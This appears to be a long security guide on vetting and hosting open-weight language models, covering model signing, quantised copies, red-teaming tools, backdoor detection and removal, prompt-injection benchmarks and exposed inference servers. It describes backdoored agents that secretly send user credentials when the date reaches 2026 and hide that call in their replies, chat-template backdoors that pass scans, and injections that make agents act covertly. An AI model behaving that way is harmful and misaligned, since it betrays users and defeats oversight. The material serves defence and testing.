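The researchers uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, and the files passed its security scans. They contained no malware or unsafe pickle, only a template that added text, as templates normally do. A 2024 patch to llama-cpp-python, a program that runs GGUF models, fixed an earlier flaw that let templates execute code on the machine, but it doesn't stop this attack. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, whose desktop program runs local models, had committed to a fix when the study came out.

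The researchers altered the templates themselves, so the study shows that the attack works but not how often criminals use it. The attack is also one of the easier ones to catch, because a template is readable text that a reviewer can compare line by line with the one in the publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this comparison would work across a whole platform, since many people customise templates for good reasons, but a company with a few models can read the differences.

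### From download to approved copy

Developers who load models often seem to skip such checks. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22%, in at least one project. One flagged model, a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories. They also looked for recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models, and found none that verified where a model came from. A program that loads a model by name will normally load whatever files are stored under that name. However, a flag doesn't prove an attack, and some companies may check models in a separate system outside their public code.

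A company can put the checks in one intake procedure and allow no other route to its servers.

1. **Choose the publisher's original.** Model hubs contain many copies, some under names that imitate popular models, so it is safer to follow a link from the publisher's own website. On Hugging Face, a verified badge confirms which organisation owns the account, but it doesn't mean that anyone has audited the files. Where there is a choice, the company should take safetensors weights and a version that loads without custom code.

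2. **Pin the exact revision.** A name such as "main" points to whatever the publisher uploaded last, while a commit identifier always points to the same files. Custom code can undo this by downloading more files when it runs. Bandit found 3,803 such unsafe downloads in the Hugging Face code that Siddiq and colleagues examined, so the reviewer should look for them and pin those files too.

3. **Verify the hashes and the signature.** A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Comparing it with the publisher's list catches a damaged or altered download, but an attacker who controls the page can replace the list as well. A signature guards against that, if the publisher supplies one.

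4. **Scan the files.** This means a pickle scanner and a malware scanner for the whole download, a static analyser for any Python, and a comparison of the chat template with the original. Someone should also read the Python that runs at loading. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which disguised pickle attacks got past PickleScan, so a clean result shows only that the scanner recognised nothing.

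5. **Load the model in a sandbox without egress.** The sandbox should contain no real passwords or company data, and it should log every file the process opens and every connection it attempts. Any attempted connection needs an explanation. Malicious code can also wait, which is why the production server needs similar limits. Tests for backdoors in the weights can run here too.

6. **Store an approved copy internally.** The company keeps the files with their hashes, the revision, the reviewer's name and the date, and its servers load models only from this store.

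The last step fails if a server can still fetch a model from somewhere else. Many companies run their servers on Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts programs across a group of machines. KServe, a widely used model-serving platform for Kubernetes, usually downloads the model each time a new server starts. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that the files at the download address can change from one day to the next, and that KServe doesn't check them against anything.

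Kliukovkin, who contributes code to KServe, has proposed that its download component reject files that fail a hash or signature check. The check adds little time if the hash is calculated while the files arrive. This added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The proposal was still under review when the paper came out in July 2026.

A company can package approved models as container images, the format Kubernetes already uses for programs, and refer to each one by its hash. Each machine then keeps its own copy. In Kliukovkin's tests, once a machine had its copy of a 140-gigabyte model, starting another server with it took 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes to download the model again. The first load on a machine took up to twice as long as a plain download.

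### How OpenSSF model signing works

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The publisher first makes a manifest, which lists each file's name and hash. A program calculates the hash hᵢ = H(fᵢ) of each file fᵢ, usually with the SHA-256 function. SHA-256 hashes are 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

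The publisher then signs the manifest M with a private key, producing a signature s = Sign(private key, M). Only the holder of that key can produce s, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The publisher puts the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in one small file beside the model, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

Publishers can sign model files with a long-term key or through a service called Sigstore, which avoids the risk of losing a long-term key. The publisher logs in to Sigstore with an existing account, such as a work email. The service issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account, and a public log records the signing.

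The company that downloads the model recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It also checks the signature against the public key and confirms that the key belongs to the expected publisher. Without this last check, the company could accept a model that an attacker had altered and signed under another name, because the signature would still be valid. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the email identity that users should require when they verify a Granite model.

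A signature covers only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which lets an attacker change those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release, and verifying it when the model runs, prevents the attack that the paper studies. But even a complete signature shows only who published the files and that nobody has changed them since, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it.

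It is unclear how many major publishers sign their models, as there is no current count. IBM signs its Granite models, and NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue. Red Hat also signs the packaged copy of Granite that it distributes, according to its verification instructions. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) says that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, supports the signing format, but publishers there may not use it.

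Requiring publishers to sign model files would probably increase the number of signed files. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face and three registries for ordinary software, found that signing requirements led to more signatures and that publishers who started signing tended to continue.

If the model files have no signature, a company can record the hashes at its first download and compare them with a copy the publisher has posted elsewhere. This would reveal a later change, or tampering on one of the sites. It wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over the publisher's accounts on both sites.

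### A third party's quantised copy

Suppose the company with the purchasing assistant wants to run IBM's Granite 4.2 3B on a small server. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 6 gigabytes. An engineer finds a 4-bit GGUF copy of about 2 gigabytes, made by a well-known volunteer, and downloads that instead. IBM's signature on the original doesn't cover this copy.

Suppose a weight is 0.113 in IBM's file. The volunteer's file stores it as a scale of 0.05 and the whole number 2, which the server multiplies to get 0.10. The two files therefore have different hashes, and IBM's manifest lists only the hash of IBM's file. If someone changed the 2 to a 3, the server would use 0.15. Checking IBM's signature wouldn't detect the change, because IBM calculated the signature from its own file.

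The volunteer could sign the copy too. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature would prove who made the copy but not that it is faithful to the original, since a dishonest maker can sign an altered file just as easily. To check the copy, the company has to repeat the quantisation and see whether it gets the same result.

Popular copies of models rarely come with enough information to reproduce the files exactly. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded all the information needed. Only 19 named the version of llama.cpp, the program that makes many of these files, and none named the compiler or the type of processor, both of which can affect rounding.

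Liu and Tsai had more success when they filled in the missing details themselves. In one test, they used a volunteer's copy of this model. Using only the information on the model's page, they matched 263 of its 363 tensors. The volunteer had stored some tensors in more bits than the standard 4-bit setting does. When Liu and Tsai copied those settings from the file, all 363 tensors matched exactly.

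That result still doesn't connect the copy to IBM's signature. Liu and Tsai started from the volunteer's own full-precision GGUF file, so their test would have missed a change made while converting IBM's files to that format. They also compared only the weights, so they didn't check the chat template, which is in another part of the file.

A close match isn't good enough either. Untampered copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model differed slightly between machines, and about 2 million small, scattered changes to its weights could have passed for these differences. In another test, Liu and Tsai changed the model's next word with edits too small for any of their statistical checks to detect.

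The company could close these gaps by verifying IBM's signature, converting the original files and quantising them to 4 bits itself, instead of using the volunteer's model. llama.cpp can do the quantising on an ordinary processor. The company can reuse the volunteer's choice of bits for each tensor, which is only a list of number formats. It can then sign the result with its own key.

It should record the program version, the compiler settings and any calibration file, which contains statistics the program uses to determine where precision matters most. With these details, a second engineer can repeat the work and compare hashes. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one calibration file from the same text, the numbers differed slightly, and 141 of the 335 tensors in the resulting model changed. They also found that one compiler setting made 4-bit results identical on the two types of processor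 they tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

The company still has to trust IBM even if it quantises the model itself. Researchers have made models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only once someone quantises them, so the company has to test the 4-bit version as well as the original.

A company may be unable to work from a model's full-precision weights because the publisher hasn't released them or because they are too large for the company to handle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits. If the publisher offers its own quantised version, the company should use that. Otherwise, it can accept a third party's quantised copy and record this as an open risk. The entry should give the copy's maker and hash, state that nobody has verified the weights against the original, and include the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date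 for reviewing it.

Until then, the company can compare the template with the publisher's, keep the model away from confidential documents and give it no tools. These limits reduce the damage a tampered model could do, but they would make it useless as a purchasing assistant. The original is only 6 gigabytes and IBM has signed it, so quantising it in-house is the better choice.

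## Testing the model for backdoors and weak safeguards

A company that has quantised IBM's model itself, signed the result and loaded it in a sandbox knows where the files came from, but not yet how the model will behave. Someone may have planted a backdoor before IBM signed the files. The model may follow an instruction hidden in a courier's contract. Quantising may also have weakened the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

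Each possibility needs its own test, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models, found this with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used after its break-in. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests in chat, but it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks.

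### Four open-source testing tools

garak is a free scanner with more than 190 probes. Each probe sends the model a set of prompts meant to provoke one kind of failure, such as leaking data or inventing facts. A detector then scores the answers, either by searching for keywords or with a trained classifier. One group of probes repeats a harmful request in different grammatical tenses, as *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) describes, since a model may refuse to explain how to do something but explain how people once did it.

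garak works on a bare model and on a complete application with its guardrails and tools. Running it on both is worthwhile, because the difference between the scores gives a rough measure of what the guardrails contribute. The score depends on the detector, though. A keyword search can count a refusal as a failure if the refusal repeats the forbidden word.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* automates multi-turn attacks. In one, Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps. Tests that use only single prompts miss this kind of attack. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the network company Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used both single-turn and multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models and found vulnerabilities in all of them.

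PyRIT is less suited to testing agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, it does not itself run agents, call tools or check whether the surrounding system enforces its limits. PyRIT could show that the purchasing assistant's model complies with a request to email the price list to a stranger, but not whether the system would send the email.

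RAMPART, which Microsoft built on top of PyRIT, covers that gap. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that an engineer writes each test in the format of an ordinary software test and connects it to the agent through a small adapter. A test might put a hidden instruction in a contract, ask the assistant about the notice period, and then check which tools the assistant called. The tests can run automatically after every change to the agent to catch old weaknesses that return. RAMPART's best-developed tests are for prompt injection.

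A model may resist an attack once and fail the next time, so RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That threshold is too lenient for leaks, because an assistant that sends the price list 30% of the time would still pass a ten-run test 38% of the time. A company should require every run to be safe when a single failure does serious harm, and it should use many more than ten runs.

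The other three tools mostly come with ready-made attacks, whereas ASSERT starts from the company's own rules. Suppose the assistant may draft notice letters but must not send one without a manager's approval. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes how the program turns such a rule into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which staff can edit. The program then generates test cases, runs them, records every tool call, and has a language model judge each result and cite the rule it applied.

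In Microsoft's validation, these judges usually agreed with human reviewers in 80% to 90% of cases, while the humans agreed with each other in about 90%. The generated tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those from a comparable in-house method. These are the vendor's own figures. Microsoft also warns that vague rules produce vague tests and that a good score does not certify compliance.

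| Tool | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Known weaknesses of many kinds, in a bare model or a whole application | Failures its detectors don't recognise; breaches of company-specific rules |
| PyRIT | Weaknesses that emerge over a conversation | Whether a tool call runs or a permission check stops it |
| RAMPART | Harmful tool calls after an injection; old failures that return | Attacks for which nobody has written a test |
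| ASSERT | Breaches of the company's written rules | Breaches of unwritten or vague rules; failures the judge misreads |

None of the four is likely to find a backdoor unless a test happens to include its trigger.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

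p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 3,000 clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. An assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day could still fail up to about ten times daily.

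The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the server always picks the most probable token, sending one prompt 3,000 times normally gives the same answer 3,000 times, which amounts to one test. Three thousand rewordings of one attack test more than that, but far less than 3,000 different attacks would. The formula also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

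The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and a backdoor's designer can exploit that. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents with a backdoor triggered by the date. The agents worked correctly while the date in the system's instructions was before 2026. Once it was 2026, they still made the tool call the user needed but added a second one that sent the user's credentials to an outside address.

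The researchers tested six backdoored versions of two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They gave each version the same 1,000 requests twice, once with an earlier date and once with a 2026 date. One of the 4-billion-parameter versions made the malicious call in none of the requests with the earlier date and in 99.7% of those dated 2026.

By the formula, zero failures in 1,000 tests puts the failure rate below 0.3%. That estimate is correct for requests dated before 2026 but useless for requests dated 2026. If a company had tested this model in December 2025, even a million more requests with the current date would have shown almost no leaks, and the leaks would have begun on New Year's Day. Users wouldn't have learned of the leaks from the agent either, because none of its replies to the triggered requests mentioned the extra call. The original Qwen model, shown the same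 call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

A tester who suspects a date trigger can set the system date to different years. Sending 300 requests for each of ten years would almost certainly expose this one. But Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a region, an account or a topic could also serve as the trigger. If the trigger is a supplier's name that appears in one request in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 3% chance of containing it. In normal use, at 10,000 requests a day, the name would come up about every ten days.

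### Looking for a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways to detect their own backdoor, and three worked.

The easiest test before deployment is to make the model's output more random by raising the inference server's temperature setting, *T*. The server gives token *i* a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the model's score for that token. Raising T from 1 to 2 replaces the odds between two tokens with their square root. A token that was 10,000 times less likely than another becomes 100 times less likely, so behaviour that the model normally suppresses occasionally appears.

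The researchers ran 1,000 prompts without the trigger through each backdoored model ten times. The models made the malicious call in 1.0% to 2.5% of cases at a temperature of 1.5, and in 2.1% to 4.1% at a temperature of 2.0. A comparison model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples never made the call in 12,000 trials. At those rates, a few hundred prompts would probably produce the call at least once, so a company could easily afford the test.

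The hard part is recognising the call. The researchers searched for its exact text, which they had written themselves. A company would have to spot an unknown malicious call among outputs that the high temperature has made erratic. The researchers suggest using a classifier for this, but they didn't test one on high-temperature outputs.

In another successful test, Pallakonda and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far each fine-tuned model's weights had moved from those of the original Qwen model. The statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions F₁ and F₂ of two sets of numbers, max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|. They took the largest value across a model's tensors as its result.

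| Model size | Clean fine-tuning | Backdoored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.5 |

The backdoored model moved further than the clean one at both sizes. However, the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved four times as far as the backdoored 4-billion-parameter one, so no fixed threshold separates clean models from backdoored ones. The auditor therefore has to train a clean model by the same recipe for comparison. A site such as Hugging Face might be able to do that, but few of its users could.

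Standard safety and factuality benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, because they average over ordinary inputs, on which the backdoored model behaves like a clean one. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, the backdoored models scored better than the clean ones.

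The researchers had the most success checking tool calls as the agent made them. A small classifier screened each call, and a language model reviewed the ones it marked as critical. On 10,007 calls, this monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. Every malicious call was the same, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other kinds. If false alarms occur independently, an agent that makes 50 legitimate calls per task would trigger at least one in 58% of tasks. Because the monitor works while the agent is running, it can stop a backdoor from doing harm but can't establish that a model is safe to use.

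Tests on a single model family, trigger and payload are a narrow basis for judging any of these methods, but other researchers have tested detectors on a wider range of models. For *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) built a scanner that combines weight comparisons, a search for triggers, measurements of the model's internal activity and inspection of its output. Tanveer ran it on five model files with backdoors and 17 clean ones. The scanner labelled four of the files with backdoors "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious".

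The scanner therefore labeled every clean file "suspicious" instead of clearing it or calling it backdoored. A company learns almost nothing from that label if every clean file gets it. The sample is also so small that four detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Tanveer describes these files as a development set, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

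A Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has the best published detection record of the methods that need only the suspect model. It samples text from the model because a backdoored model may have memorised its trigger and may reproduce it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

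At those rates, a clean scan would cut the odds of a backdoor to about one-eighth of their prior value (5/41). That is useful evidence but far from proof, and the estimate applies only to backdoors that produce a fixed output. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies more, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

Memorised triggers may also appear too rarely in a model's output to help testers find a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

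A method that only reads the weights avoids this problem because it doesn't sample from the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The method failed on backdoors that Khilar designed to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in parts of the weights. An attacker who knows how a published detector works can also design backdoors to evade it.

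*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, which should now make better comparisons possible. Testers receive the weights and know which harmful behaviour to look for, but they have no training data or clean copy for comparison, and they don't know for certain whether a given model has a backdoor. Most companies would be in a similar position, except that they might not know which behaviour to look for.

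Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these studies. None reports a deliberate backdoor in weights a major AI developer released. The studies show that such a backdoor is possible and hard to find, but they don't estimate how common it is. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because most of the work tests detectors on models built for testing, and no existing scanner could certify that a large model is free of backdoors.

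The risk is hard to measure, but it is higher for third-party derivatives than for a major developer's own releases. A major developer has a reputation to lose, whereas anyone can upload a fine-tuned or quantised version under a new account. Pallakonda and colleagues single out quantised copies because many people who run models locally use them. A company with limited time should test third-party derivatives first, or avoid them.

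### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

Since a company may never find a trigger, it could try to remove any possible backdoor. One proposed method is to fine-tune a known backdoor into the model and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that an unknown one will disappear as well. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B with tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The planted backdoors made the agent delete files, transfer money or send data to outsiders. Their triggers included place names, network addresses and languages.

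Across 115 experiments, adding the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived fully or in part. For the rest, the original trigger now set off the known backdoor's action.

Training the model to ignore the known trigger removed most of the surviving backdoors. When the researchers trained it to carry on with the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the attack stayed below that rate in only 14 of 18 runs. The first approach lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

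Adding a known backdoor erased only 36% of the original backdoors in models that had two to four, compared with 56% in models that had one. Training the model to ignore the added trigger still reduced the success rate of the original attacks to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These rates make the method worth considering for a model the company already plans to fine-tune. But the researchers could check each result because they knew the trigger. A company that doesn't know the trigger would see normal behaviour whether or not the method had worked. The researchers also found traces of the trigger in the model's internal activity after the malicious behaviour had stopped. They tested only one model and one training schedule, and an attacker could design a backdoor to survive further training.

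The treatment also changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer applies and the company has to repeat its other tests. If a clean original is available from a trusted publisher, it is simpler to start again from that.

### How well open-weight models resist prompt injection

Prompt injection is easier to test for than a backdoor, because the tester can write the malicious instructions. The largest comparison comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with help from AI developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models.

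In each scenario, an attacker could write part of an email, file, web page or similar material that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. For one attack to succeed, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The rate for Kimi K2, an open-weight model, was 4.8%. Even though few attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, attackers beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They beat DeepSeek V3.1, which is open-weight, in every scenario it was tested in.

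The researchers then collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models and two additional ones. They used a slightly smaller set for the two Kimi K2 versions because those models can't read images.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without thinking | Open | 35% |
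| Kimi K2, with thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, but two of the three worst results in the table were for closed models. The figures somewhat exaggerate the differences between models because the collection includes attacks that had already worked on the model being tested, and more of these came from models that failed often.

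Attacks that succeeded against strong models also worked widely on weak ones. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen worked on Opus. A company testing an open-weight model should therefore include attacks that succeeded against the most resistant closed models. It should also try the 95 attacks on Qwen that the researchers published, since attackers can download them too.

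The competition probably overstates the danger in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause, whereas an outsider attacking the purchasing assistant would have to guess what tools it has. However, the agent had only one turn in which to fail, which may understate the danger.

All these models have newer successors, and the best open-weight models have improved. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US ones, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In its July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI built a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried 31 publicly available attacks. It picked the most effective attack for each model and situation, and none of these hijacked GLM-5.2.

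CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the closed US models. This part covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, with five runs per model, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for the exact size of the gap. The two tests gave different results, which is a reason not to rely on a scanner's stock of known attacks.

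### Whether the gap comes from the model or from filters

If closed models do better because of the provider's filters, a self-hosting company could close much of the gap by adding its own. If the difference comes from training, the company would need a better model.

CAISI tested the closed models as the public gets them, with the providers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 with no added filters, as a company would if it downloaded and served them without adding its own. This is a fair comparison of what a company would get from each option, but it doesn't separate the effects of training and filtering.

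The competition results suggest that training accounts for a substantial part of a model's resistance. Claude Opus 4.5 was more resistant than Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.5% against 1.3%), and Gemini 3 Pro was far more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though each pair comes from one company. Different filters could explain some of these gaps, but not the five-point difference between the two versions of Kimi K2, if the researchers served both in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

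Running the same closed model against the same injections with its filters on and off would directly measure how much the filters contribute. Neither the competition nor CAISI's assessment did this, and the answer remains unknown. A self-hosting company can measure the contribution of its own guardrails by running its RAMPART tests with them on and then off.

### Whether changes to the model have weakened its refusals

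Anyone who holds a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusals. UK AISI says people can strip safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. A company that wants its model to refuse harmful requests is more likely to lose some of that protection by accident when it fine-tunes or quantises the model.

Pallakonda and colleagues' clean comparison model gives a small example of such a side effect. They fine-tuned it only on harmless conversations about software, yet the 8-billion-parameter version scored lower on TruthfulQA than the original Qwen model. This shows that narrow, harmless training can change behaviour elsewhere, but it isn't evidence about refusals, because TruthfulQA measures truthfulness.

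Checks on a compressed model often don't test its refusals. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight because Z.ai appears to serve it that way. To confirm that compression hadn't significantly damaged the model, CAISI reproduced the developer's results on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. This was a sensible way to check the model's ability, but it didn't test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

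The most informative test compares the original model directly with the changed one, using the same prompts, template and settings. Suppose the purchasing company sends 500 harmful requests to the 16-bit Granite model and to its own 4-bit copy. The original refuses 480 and the copy refuses 465, a drop of three percentage points that could be due to chance.

To find out, the company should look only at the requests on which the two models differ. Suppose the copy answered 20 that the original had refused, and refused 5 that the original had answered. If quantising made no difference, each of these 25 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then be about 0.4%, so the company should conclude that quantising weakened the refusals.

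The prompts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also include tasks in which the model uses tools, because GLM-5.2 refused hacking questions in conversation but built attacks as an agent. A person should read the answers on which the models differ. With 25 of them, that takes less than an hour and avoids relying on an automated judge.

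The company should run this comparison on its own server. Anzen Research, a little-known audit group, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that some of the refusal rates reflected the provider's filters as well as the model. A team that measures refusals through a provider's API may find that the downloaded model refuses fewer requests without those filters.

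## Securing the inference server and its network

A model that passes every test can still leak data if strangers can reach the server that runs it. Inference servers are ordinary network programs, and some popular ones answer requests without requiring a login.

### How a private model becomes public

By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Its API requires no login, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that the maintainers don't plan to add one. The missing login does little harm as long as other machines can't connect.

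Suppose the purchasing company moves the assistant's harness to a second machine. Ollama now has to accept connections from that machine, and the quickest way to allow this is to change its listening address to 0.0.0.0, which makes it listen on every network its own machine is attached to. If Ollama's machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the port, anyone on the internet can use the model. The assistant works as before, so nobody at the company has a reason to check whether the model is exposed.

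Programs in front of the model can expose it too. Open WebUI gives staff a chat page with a login, but the login doesn't protect the model if the model's own port is also open. A gateway such as LiteLLM passes requests from many applications to many models and stores the keys to all those models, so an intruder who breaks into it may get the keys too.

Through an open Ollama port, an intruder can list the models, read their system prompts, and in some cases copy weights that the company has fine-tuned. The port alone doesn't expose company documents, because the harness supplies those to the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by a security company's research team, found that 48% of open Ollama hosts advertised tool calling, which it rates as the most severe risk. But that label describes only the model, so an intruder would also have to reach the harness to get anything confidential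 from a request to summarise the project roadmap.

An intruder can also delete a model or create an altered one under the same name. After the company has finished its intake checks, the intruder could plant a chat-template backdoor like those Fogel and colleagues describe.

The intruder can also use the company's graphics processors for free. Ollama can forward requests to paid cloud models, so the company may receive a bill as well.

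### What attackers tried on decoy servers

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured what happens to an open server by running honeypots, decoys that record everyone who contacts them. The decoys imitated Ollama's replies and delays but had no model behind them. One version gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of each visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums or repeat a word.

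The researchers put one decoy of each kind in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network. Over the 84 days from June 29 to September 20, 2026, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server and its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Output from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
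| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

More than half of the requests for output were arithmetic problems, such as 7 times 8. A visitor who got a correct answer would know that the model works.

Some visitors tried to make the server return files containing cloud passwords and login keys, reach other services on the internal network, or install software that mines cryptocurrency. In 29 attempts, they gave a new model the name of an official one. In another 27 requests, they planted instructions that would make a model ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. Visitors also asked the decoys 501 times to download models modified to remove their refusals, though they openly sought harmful material in only 19 prompts.

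The total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the traffic, and some visitors were legitimate scanning services. Because the decoys contained nothing to break into, they also provided no evidence of what happens after a successful break-in.

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which a fraud-detection company put 14 decoys imitating Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM online in late October. The first malicious request came within five hours, so attackers may find a port even if a company opens it only for an afternoon's testing.

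### How many servers are open

In the newest count, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports a broader count by Mysterium VPN, in which only 2% of the exposed endpoints had a web login.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
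|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, November 2026 | Open Ollama servers, one scan | 7,675 |
| Mysterium VPN, September 2026 | Exposed AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys | Every Ollama host seen over 293 days | 175,108 |

The largest figure is a running total. SentinelLABS saw 36% of those hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. LeakIX and Rapid7 used different methods, so Rapid7's lower figure doesn't show that the problem is shrinking. Censys found that exposed AI infrastructure as a whole grew 63% in nine months (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

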